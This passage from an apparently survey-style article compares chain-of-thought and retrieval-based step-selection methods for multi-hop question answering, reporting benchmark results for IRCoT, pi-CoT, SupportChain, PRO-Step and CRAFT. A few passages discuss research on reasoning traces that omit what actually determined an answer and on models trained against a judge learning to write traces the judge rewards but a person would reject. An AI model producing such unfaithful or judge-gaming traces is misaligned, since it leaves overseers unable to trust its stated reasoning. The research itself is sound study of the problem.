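The evaluation organisation METR has a different objection, which is that a model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint that simply states the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test with 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decode. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue.

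METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not use the clue without written reasoning. There were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably do that, even on hard clues. METR also had to prompt the models unnaturally to make them use the clues consistently, which may have encouraged them to show more of their work.

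These results are fairly consistent with the earlier ones. A model's answer tends to depend on its written reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it, but when the task is easy, the written reasoning may omit much of what determined the answer. A current model may be able to look up three facts without writing anything down, so its trace on a short multi-hop question is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer than its trace on a long proof.

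### Early wrong steps

If an answer does depend on the reasoning, an early mistake can affect everything after it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this on competition mathematics problems with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

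Hard problems make both answers more likely to be wrong, so this does not show that the first step caused the failure. The gap remained, however, when Liao and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty. They also gave each model a correct solution as its first step, after removing the sentences that stated the final answer. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The distilled model's accuracy was 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one, and Qwen3-8B's was 71.4% and 37.0%. But the correct version nearly reveals the answer, so these gaps include the benefit of seeing a correct solution as well as the harm from an altered one.

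Their benchmark, LaBoR, gives a better estimate of the harm. It pairs 53 problems with wrong first steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Compared with seeing only the problem, starting from the wrong step lowered most models' scores by between 3.7 and 11.4 points, but it did not lower the score of the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Early mistakes therefore affect the rest of a trace, but much less than the first comparison suggests, and a strong model can recover from them.

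A plain selection loop cannot recover in this way without a search that judges partial traces early. Judging partial traces early also works for free reasoning. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings per problem and continued only the 16 that a scoring model rated highest. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as one over all 64, and used less than 30% of the text.

### Removing one needed fact

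Multi-hop questions allow a more direct test, removing part of the evidence. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three current models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model first answered a question with all the evidence, then answered it again with each required piece removed in turn.

The behavioral necessity rate (BNR) measures how often the missing piece made a difference. It covers only the *N* questions that the model answered correctly with all the evidence:

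BNR = (1/*N*) × Σ (removals that led to a wrong answer / pieces removed one at a time)

The sum runs over those *N* questions. If every piece were necessary, the rate would be 100%. The table shows average percentages across the three models. In the control condition, Tao and colleagues removed a similar amount of text that wasn't needed to answer the question.

| Test set | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, one needed piece removed |
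|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |

On HotpotQA, removing a supposedly necessary piece of evidence left the answer correct about five times out of six. Tao and colleagues also tested two datasets with misleading chains of facts meant to make shortcuts harder. On these, removing the evidence made more of the correct answers wrong (43.5% and 48.9%), but most stayed correct.

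A low rate does not show that the models ignored the evidence when they had it, because a model may follow the intended chain when all the facts are present and reach the answer another way only when one is missing. The procedure removed a whole paragraph on MuSiQue but only the marked sentences from one article on the other two datasets, where the remaining text may have contained clues.

### Routes around the intended chain

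Tao and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reach the answer without the intended chain. It may have memorized the answer during training. It may find a shorter path through evidence that the annotators did not mark, such as a passage that calls Rosa Lind "the Norland-born director of Grey Harbour". Or it may use a surface cue, such as the text containing only one name of the right type.

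Surface cues could make most of the Grey Harbour facts unnecessary. Without F1, which names the director, a model could still guess Rosa Lind because the facts mention nobody else. Without F2, which gives her birthplace, it could guess Tarn because no other town is mentioned. Only removing F3, which places Tarn in Norland, would leave the model unable to infer the answer. The behavioral necessity rate for this question would be one in three, even though all three hops in the annotated chain are sound.

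To close these routes, Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people, works and places with invented ones, so that a model can't answer from memory, and split some facts into two statements that the model has to combine. They also added complete paths to wrong answers. For Grey Harbour, the facts in such a path might be that Ivo Marr produced the film, that he was born in Sund, and that Sund is a town in Sudland. A model then has to know who directed the film, because it can no longer guess from the only name.

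On the rebuilt questions, the average rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy when the models had all the evidence was between 68.5% and 83.5%, so the questions were harder but still answerable. Removing unneeded text did little damage. A test on 73 of the questions shows how much each change contributed, in percent and averaged over the three models.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, all evidence | BNR |
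|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, plus one of two types of competing path | 87.9–89.8 | 85.2–86.8 |
| The same, plus both types | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Changing the names and rewriting the evidence more than doubled the rate and barely affected accuracy. This suggests that the models had often been answering from memory, although the rewriting may account for some of the increase. The competing paths produced the remaining increase, probably both by removing surface cues and by offering a convincing wrong answer once the right evidence is gone. The 94.4% therefore shows that these questions require their evidence, but not that the models reasoned differently about them.

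Even when nothing was missing from the rebuilt questions, 64–70% of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a planned wrong path. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.6% on the original questions to 17.8% on the rebuilt ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 79.3% to 31.5%.

Tao and colleagues made a harder version with 216 questions about long documents, some over 500,000 tokens. Among 16 models, Claude Opus 5 came first with 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 64.5%, and Kimi K2.6 last with 26.1%. The same models all scored between 58% and 72% on the existing long-document benchmark that inspired the new one. The older benchmark is multiple-choice, but the models' scores remained far apart when the new questions were multiple-choice too, so shortcuts had apparently hidden large differences in ability.

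### What this means for comparing the two methods

A correct answer on an ordinary benchmark is therefore weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning, as Zhang's HotpotQA results without any supplied facts had already suggested. The problem is worse for a model that reasons freely, because it can make up for a missed fact from memory or by guessing, which a system that draws its answer only from selected facts mostly cannot do.

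Suppose both methods miss one needed fact on 20 questions out of 100 and answer the other 80 correctly. The selection system abstains on the 20 and scores 80%. If missing a fact has the same effect as deleting it, the chain-of-thought model still answers about 73% of the 20 correctly on the original MuSiQue questions and scores nearly 95%. On the rebuilt questions, it answers only about 6% of the 20 correctly and scores 81%. Both methods find facts equally well in this example, but the original benchmark makes the chain-of-thought model look much better. *REALHOP* did not include a step-selection system, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

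Someone who only wants right answers may not mind if a model recalls some of them from memory. Relying on memory matters more when the facts are new, private or different from what the model learned in training, because the model then has no answer to recall or recalls a wrong one.

A selection system can be designed so that its answer depends on its trace. In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the inference model does not receive the question, and the answer comes from the final inference, so the question can influence the answer only through the choice of facts. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, this design keeps the direct effect close to zero, so nearly all of the influence has to pass through the trace.

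This protection is incomplete. If Tarn were a real town, an inference model given only F1 and F2 might add the country from memory. Answer options can also hint at the answer, and Creswell and Shanahan's system still answered some ProofWriter questions correctly after they removed the facts. Lanham and colleagues also suggest that this kind of reasoning may still be post-hoc, meaning that it follows a conclusion already reached. A selector given the question could be biased toward Norland from the start and choose facts that lead there. The answer would then depend on a trace that doesn't show why the selector chose those facts.

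Separating the steps seems to make the answer depend more on the stated reasoning, even without a fixed set of facts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested methods that break a question into subquestions. When the experimenters corrupted the reasoning, models changed their answers much more often with these methods than with ordinary chain of thought. Some of the dependence in Creswell and Shanahan's system may therefore come from limiting what each model call can see, rather than from the fixed set of facts.

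That limit has to apply to the last call as well. Suppose Grey Harbour were a famous film, and the selector chose F1, F2 and F4, which leave out Tarn's country. An answerer given only a conclusion from those facts would have to abstain or get the answer wrong. If it were also given the question, it could ignore the facts and recall that the director came from Norland. The answer would then be right, and every premise in the trace would come from the fact set, but the answer would not depend on the trace.

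## Results when facts must be found in large text collections

In most of the direct comparisons, the model started with the facts it needed. If the fact set is all of Wikipedia, a search must first find relevant passages for the model to reason over. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Reasoning can fail in new ways when the facts must be found in a large collection. For Grey Harbour, the search might miss the only passage about Tarn. It might find one that uses the name "Tarn-on-Sea", which a program that matches names exactly would treat as a different place. Or two passages might give different birthplaces for Rosa Lind. A passage also contains many claims, so a language model usually has to pick out the relevant one and restate it, and can make mistakes in doing so.

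Most systems for this setting combine the two methods. A language model writes a search query, a scorer ranks the passages, and the model reads the highest-ranked ones.

### IRCoT: each sentence becomes a query

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, introduced IRCoT, an early version of this combination. It works as follows:

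1. Search with the question and keep the top few paragraphs.
2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs and any reasoning so far. Keep only the first new sentence it writes.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs in all.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is" or the system has taken eight steps.
5. Give the collected paragraphs to the model again, in a separate call, to answer the question.

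One question asks in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, but the page about the ride does not give the country. Once the model has written that Mack Rides made it, the search can use that sentence to find the page about the company. In the Grey Harbour example, "Rosa Lind was born in Tarn" would be a good query for finding Tarn's country. But the search also uses sentences the model makes up, so "She was born in Vell" would lead it to the wrong town.

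The table shows IRCoT's gains, in points, over a single search that uses the question as the query. Both methods used BM25 to search and a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to reason.

| Test set | Recall of gold paragraphs | F1 score of answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +11.3 | +7.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +22.6 | +13.2 |
| MuSiQue | +12.5 | +7.1 |
| IIRC | +21.2 | No gain |

On IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete Wikipedia passages, the model did about as well without search, so many of the answers were probably already stored in its parameters. On the other three sets, chain of thought without search did much worse than IRCoT. Trivedi and colleagues also checked the written reasoning for 40 questions from each set. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of chains with a factual error on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

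### π-CoT: a logic program joins the facts

Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, use chain of thought for single hops and leave the joining to Prolog, a logic programming language. A language model first translates the question into a query. For Grey Harbour, it might be:

directed("Grey Harbour", X), born_in(X, Y), country_of(Y, Z)

The capital letters stand for unknowns. The system turns each part into an ordinary question, searches for passages, has the model answer from them, and stores the answer as a Prolog fact. If a part has no unknowns left, the model only has to say whether the statement is true. Prolog keeps every combination of values that fits the parts so far, so it can follow several candidates at once. In a final call, the model receives the passages, the extracted facts and Prolog's answer, and is supposed to copy that answer if there is one.

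Wan and colleagues tested π-CoT with Llama-3.3-70B on 500 questions from each dataset, using BM25 to search 20 million short Wikipedia passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, π-CoT had an F1 score of 57.5, compared with 42.5 for IRCoT and 40.4 for chain of thought after a single search. On MuSiQue, π-CoT scored 25.7, only slightly ahead of IRCoT at 24.5, while chain of thought after a single search scored 18.1.

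They also compared π-CoT with plain chain of thought when all the articles were in the prompt, which tests reasoning separately from search. One of the two models was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. PhantomWiki's articles are about invented people, so a model cannot answer from memory. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test set | Llama, chain of thought | Llama, π-CoT | R1-distilled, chain of thought | R1-distilled, π-CoT |
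|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.4 | 77.7 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 83.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| MuSiQue | 63.7 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| PhantomWiki, 50 articles | 71.9 | 91.4 | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| PhantomWiki, 500 articles | 41.7 | 56.9 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

The logic program made no significant difference on the Wikipedia questions but helped a lot on PhantomWiki, especially on questions with many steps and branches. Extra model calls do not seem to explain the gain. On the 50-article version, Llama did no better with a majority vote over eight chains of thought per question than with a single chain. However, π-CoT used about 24 calls per question on that version, so the two methods did not use equal numbers of calls.

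Some failures occur because Prolog requires exact matches. One question asked what both the Hawker Hurricane and No. 1455 Flight were part of. The system extracted "Royal Air Force (RAF)" for the first and "No. 11 Group RAF" for the second, and Prolog found no match. Another question asked who wrote "Turn Me On", as performed by Norah Jones. The system extracted three writers, all wrong, and a different performer.

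π-CoT can keep conflicting answers as separate branches, but it has no way to decide between them. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyCE-RAG*, address this more directly. Their system links entities and passages in a graph, scores chains of evidence before the model writes anything, and presents supporting and contradictory chains separately. This is closer to pure step selection, although a language model still extracts the facts and writes the answer.

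### SupportChain: each hop needs a quotation

*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) requires a quotation for each hop. A language model splits the question into single-hop questions. For each one, an embedding model finds eight passages, and the language model returns the number of one passage, a sentence copied from it and a short answer. The system inserts that answer into the next question. At the end, the language model receives five of the passages and the answer to each hop.

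Between 95% and 99% of the quotations appeared word for word in the cited passage, so a program can check where nearly every hop came from. Checking whether a quotation supports the answer is harder. For "Where was Mary's betrothed born?", the system correctly identified Joseph, then accurately quoted a sentence about Jefferson Davis's birth in Fairview, Kentucky. In another case, the system looked for a man's wife instead of his mother, though all its quotations were accurate.

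SupportChain can also answer the same question several times and combine the results. A small statistical model estimates the reliability *r* of each run from features such as whether the last hop agrees with the final answer. The support for an answer *a* is then

S(*a*) = 1 − Π (1 − *r*), multiplied over the runs that gave *a*

Two runs with a reliability of 0.3 give a support of 0.51, so a single run with a reliability of 0.8 outweighs them. On MuSiQue, this rule scored 3.4 points higher than a majority vote over the same runs. But it wrongly treats runs of the same model as independent. On one question, three runs agreed on the wrong year and outweighed the one run that had the right year.

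Support also helps decide when to abstain. F1 was 84.7 on the half of the MuSiQue questions with the highest support, compared with 63.0 on all the questions.

It is unclear how much the quotations themselves improve accuracy. Leaving the quotation features out of the reliability model made almost no difference, and none of the design changes Gu reports removes the quotations from the chain.

### Comparing like with like

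π-CoT and SupportChain happen to share a test: the same 1,000 questions per set, the same collections of about 6,000 to 12,000 passages, and the same embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. Both studies also ran HippoRAG 2, which has a language model build a graph of facts from the whole collection in advance. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | Language model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
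| One similarity search | Llama-3.3-70B | 74.5 | 63.2 | 44.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.3 | 72.0 | 49.5 |
| π-CoT | Llama-3.3-70B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 56.2 |
| One similarity search | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0 | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| IRCoT | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.6 | 59.7 | 43.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7 | 72.3 | 45.8 |
| SupportChain, one run | Qwen3.5-9B | 76.5 | 78.2 | 59.8 |
| SupportChain, four runs merged | Qwen3.5-9B | 78.0 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

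Breaking the question into hops affected MuSiQue scores much more than the choice of language model did. With one search, Llama scored about 4 points higher than the much smaller but newer Qwen model, while one run of SupportChain raised Qwen's score by 19 points. On HotpotQA, where many questions allow shortcuts, no method gained more than about 3 points over a single search.

The single search with Qwen is also the closest thing here to a plain baseline for both methods. It chose the top five passages by embedding similarity alone, then prompted the model to reason step by step before answering. Unlike step selection, it chose all the passages at once. None of the main systems in these studies uses embedding similarity to pick a new fact at each hop without a language model writing the query.

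The baselines in the other studies vary:

| Study | Chain of thought without repeated search | Passages chosen once by embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues | From memory, and after one search | No, the search used word overlap |
| Wan and colleagues | After one search, and with all articles supplied | In the shared test |
| Gu | After one search | Yes |

IRCoT's advantage over a single search has also shrunk since 2022. In the shared test with Qwen, the advantage was 0.6 to 4.3 points. In the full-Wikipedia test with Llama, it ranged from 0.3 points on HotpotQA to 6.4 on MuSiQue. This may be because newer models make better use of the first set of passages, but the later studies also used different prompts and search settings.

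### Missing passages and misread passages

Gu looked for the first hop that failed in each of 500 MuSiQue questions, using one run of SupportChain per question. In 33.2% of the questions, the search had found the right passage for that hop but the model had not produced the right answer. In 5.2%, the passage was missing. In a second set of 500 questions, the figures were 28.4% and 6.8%. This suggests that better reading would help a 9-billion-parameter model far more than better selection.

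"Misread" is too strong for many of these cases. In 65 of the 166 questions behind the 33.2%, the model used the right passage but its answer differed from the reference, usually in wording or level of detail, such as a county instead of a town. In another 32, the plan had a different number of hops from the reference. The model took its answer from the wrong passage in 48 cases and gave no answer in 14. Counting only those 62 as misreadings lowers the share to 12.4% of all questions, still more than twice the share with a missing passage.

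The passages were also unusually easy to find, because the language model had already written a separate question for each hop and the collection was small. A single similarity search put every gold passage in the top five for only 37.4% of MuSiQue's test questions, while SupportChain's five passages included them all for 58.8%. When Wan and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia with BM25, π-CoT found all the gold passages for 66 of 500 MuSiQue questions. Its F1 score was 56.4 on those questions and 12.7 on the 198 for which it found none.

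Another study on MuSiQue, *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), attributes more of the errors to search. It tested an agent that chose its own searches, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. In one version, the agent was missing a needed passage in 383 of its 577 wrong answers. The researchers then required the agent to clear a checklist of unanswered sub-questions before answering. The search tool and the collection stayed the same, so the earlier version could also have found any passage that the new version recovered.

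Failures with a missing passage fell to 274, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. The agent now more often answered too early, reasoned badly or gave up. Part of this shift comes from the labelling, because the checklist revealed early answers that would previously have counted as missing evidence. Even so, better searching helped little without better judgement about when the evidence was sufficient.

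Two related failures are hard to classify as either search or reading errors. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that run a search, see short previews of the results, and answer without opening any passage. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that searching again helped when the first search had missed the right passage, but not when it had found that passage and the passage didn't state the needed fact. In those cases, the answer often appeared elsewhere in the collection, but no passage stated the relation that the question depended on.

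### Whether larger models read better

Gu tested only the 9-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode off. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same retrieved text, usually about 10,000 tokens. When the smaller model answered wrongly, the correct answer was in that text 73–84% of the time. Their results imply 71–77% for the larger model.

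On the MuSiQue questions whose answer was in the text, the larger model still did better, getting 40.3% right compared with 27.5% for the small model. The text did not necessarily contain all the facts leading to that answer, so some of these errors may still be search failures.

The prompt also affected scores. Zarrinkia and colleagues compared direct answers with two kinds of chain of thought, one that used ordinary sub-questions and one that first wrote a formal database query. On MuSiQue, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35.2% with direct answers, 38.2% with sub-questions and 43.8% with the query. On HotpotQA, the small model did better with sub-questions (75.6%) than with the query (70.6%), possibly because it made more mistakes in the formal syntax.

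Current models probably misread evidence much less often. When given all the evidence, the three models that Tao and colleagues tested in 2026 correctly answered 87.4% of the study's original MuSiQue questions. Some of those answers did not depend on the evidence, but the result still suggests that the 33.2% would not hold for the strongest models. As models read more accurately, missing passages should account for a larger share of the remaining errors, especially in collections much bigger than Gu's.

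### Training with a judge for each step

The systems described so far rely on prompting, whereas Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to alternate between reasoning and searching. It rewards the model only for a correct final answer, which gives little guidance on where a search went wrong. *GlobalRAG* (2025) examined 275 MuSiQue questions that Search-R1 had answered incorrectly, and in 85% of them the answer did not appear in any document Search-R1 retrieved. Often the model had no overall plan, or its searches drifted from their target.

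In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) add a judge that assesses each reasoning step. They generated 31,728 attempts at questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, then used a 32-billion-parameter model to label every step as correct or incorrect, with a reason based on both the logic and the retrieved evidence. They then trained a smaller model to produce the same kind of judgement. The labelling continues after a wrong step because a new search can correct an earlier mistake.

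The training then explores several possible next steps from each point. It gives each step *s* the value

V(*s*) = average value of the paths through *s* + α × judge's verdict

The verdict is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and α sets its weight. When two steps from the same point differ enough in value, the model trains to prefer the higher-valued one. An incorrect step that happens to lead to the right answer therefore gets less credit than it would under Search-R1's reward.

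The table shows F1 scores with Qwen2.5-7B, using embedding search over Wikipedia. The average includes two further test sets. StepSearch also gives feedback on individual steps, but Kim and colleagues argue that it still ties this feedback to the final answer.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 41.9 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 31.6 |
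| IRCoT | 42.8 | 35.1 | 13.0 | 33.0 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 42.5 | 21.2 | 40.7 |
| StepSearch | 50.7 | 47.1 | 23.1 | 42.0 |
| PRO-Step without the judge | 49.3 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.9 |
| PRO-Step | 51.6 | 51.4 | 22.4 | 44.1 |

PRO-Step beat Search-R1 by 3.4 points on average, and the judge accounts for 2.2 of them. Its clearest gain was on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, the judge made no difference to the F1 score, and Search-R1 had slightly more exact matches (13.0% against 12.5%). PRO-Step needed about 5,000 training questions, while Search-R1 used roughly 170,000, but this comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate and judge many attempts per question. The scores measure only the answers, so they do not show how much sounder the reasoning steps became.

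### Whether training for faithful traces costs accuracy

A model that must justify every step might miss some correct answers it could have guessed or remembered. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* using CRAFT, a training method for questions whose passages have already been retrieved. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct format, documents and answer.

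For the fourth reward, a language model judges whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims that those documents support, and leads to the answer. These checks cover the support for each step and the links between question, trace and answer that Chu and colleagues often found broken. The judge does not test whether the reasoning actually produced the answer, so "faithful" here means only well supported and consistent.

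| Model | MuSiQue, F1 score | MuSiQue, faithful traces | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 score | 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithful traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 48.0 | 58.5% | 66.6 | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 | 51.2% | 71.5 | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAFT | 63.0 | 83.9% | 84.2 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 68.4 | 83.4% | 81.2 | 96.0% |

Accuracy and the judge's scores rose together. CRAFT also helped models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model still answered almost no questions correctly. Much of the accuracy gain may come from the reward for right answers, so the table does not isolate the effect of training for better traces. Liu and colleagues conclude that training for better traces usually improves accuracy modestly. They checked the judge against human labels, but the same judge also supplied the training reward, so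 the models may have learned to write traces that the judge scores highly but a person would not accept.

*FaithRL* (2026) also trains models on the quality of their steps. It produced a larger share of faithful steps in successful attempts, and a smaller share of unfaithful steps in failed attempts, than two other reinforcement learning methods.

### The cost of repeated search

Combined systems usually need several model calls to achieve their accuracy gains. The table shows the average cost per MuSiQue question in two separate tests, so the F1 scores are comparable only within each test.

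| Test and system | Model calls | Tokens | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia, Llama-3.3-70B: one search | 1 | 2,400 | 18.1 |
| IRCoT | 3.5 | 45,000 | 24.5 |
| π-CoT | 5.4 | 15,000 | 25.7 |
| 11,656 passages, Qwen3.5-9B: one search | 1 | 2,129 | 40.7 |
| IRCoT | 2.3 | 4,389 | 43.5 |
| HippoRAG 2, after indexing | 2 | 5,170 | 45.8 |
| SupportChain, one run | 5.3 | 7,089 | 59.8 |
| SupportChain, four runs merged | 16.9 | 23,171 | 63.0 |

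IRCoT used ten times as many tokens in the first test as in the second, so token use depends on the implementation as well as the method. IRCoT's prompt grows as it collects passages, while π-CoT uses a separate short prompt for each hop. On a sample of 50 MuSiQue questions, π-CoT averaged 67 seconds per question, compared with 11 for a single search and 123 for IRCoT. IRCoT ran on different software, which may be partly why it was slower.

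SupportChain normally uses four runs, but when it stopped as soon as the support for an answer reached 0.6, it scored 63.2 on MuSiQue with 8.8 calls per question, about half the usual number. Preparing the full method for the whole test set took another 33.5 million tokens, a one-time step that a single run does not need.

HippoRAG 2 uses 15.6 million tokens to index the MuSiQue collection before answering any questions. It then uses about 1,900 fewer tokens per question than a single run of SupportChain, so its total token use would fall below SupportChain's after roughly 8,000 questions on the same collection, but its F1 score would still be 14 points lower.
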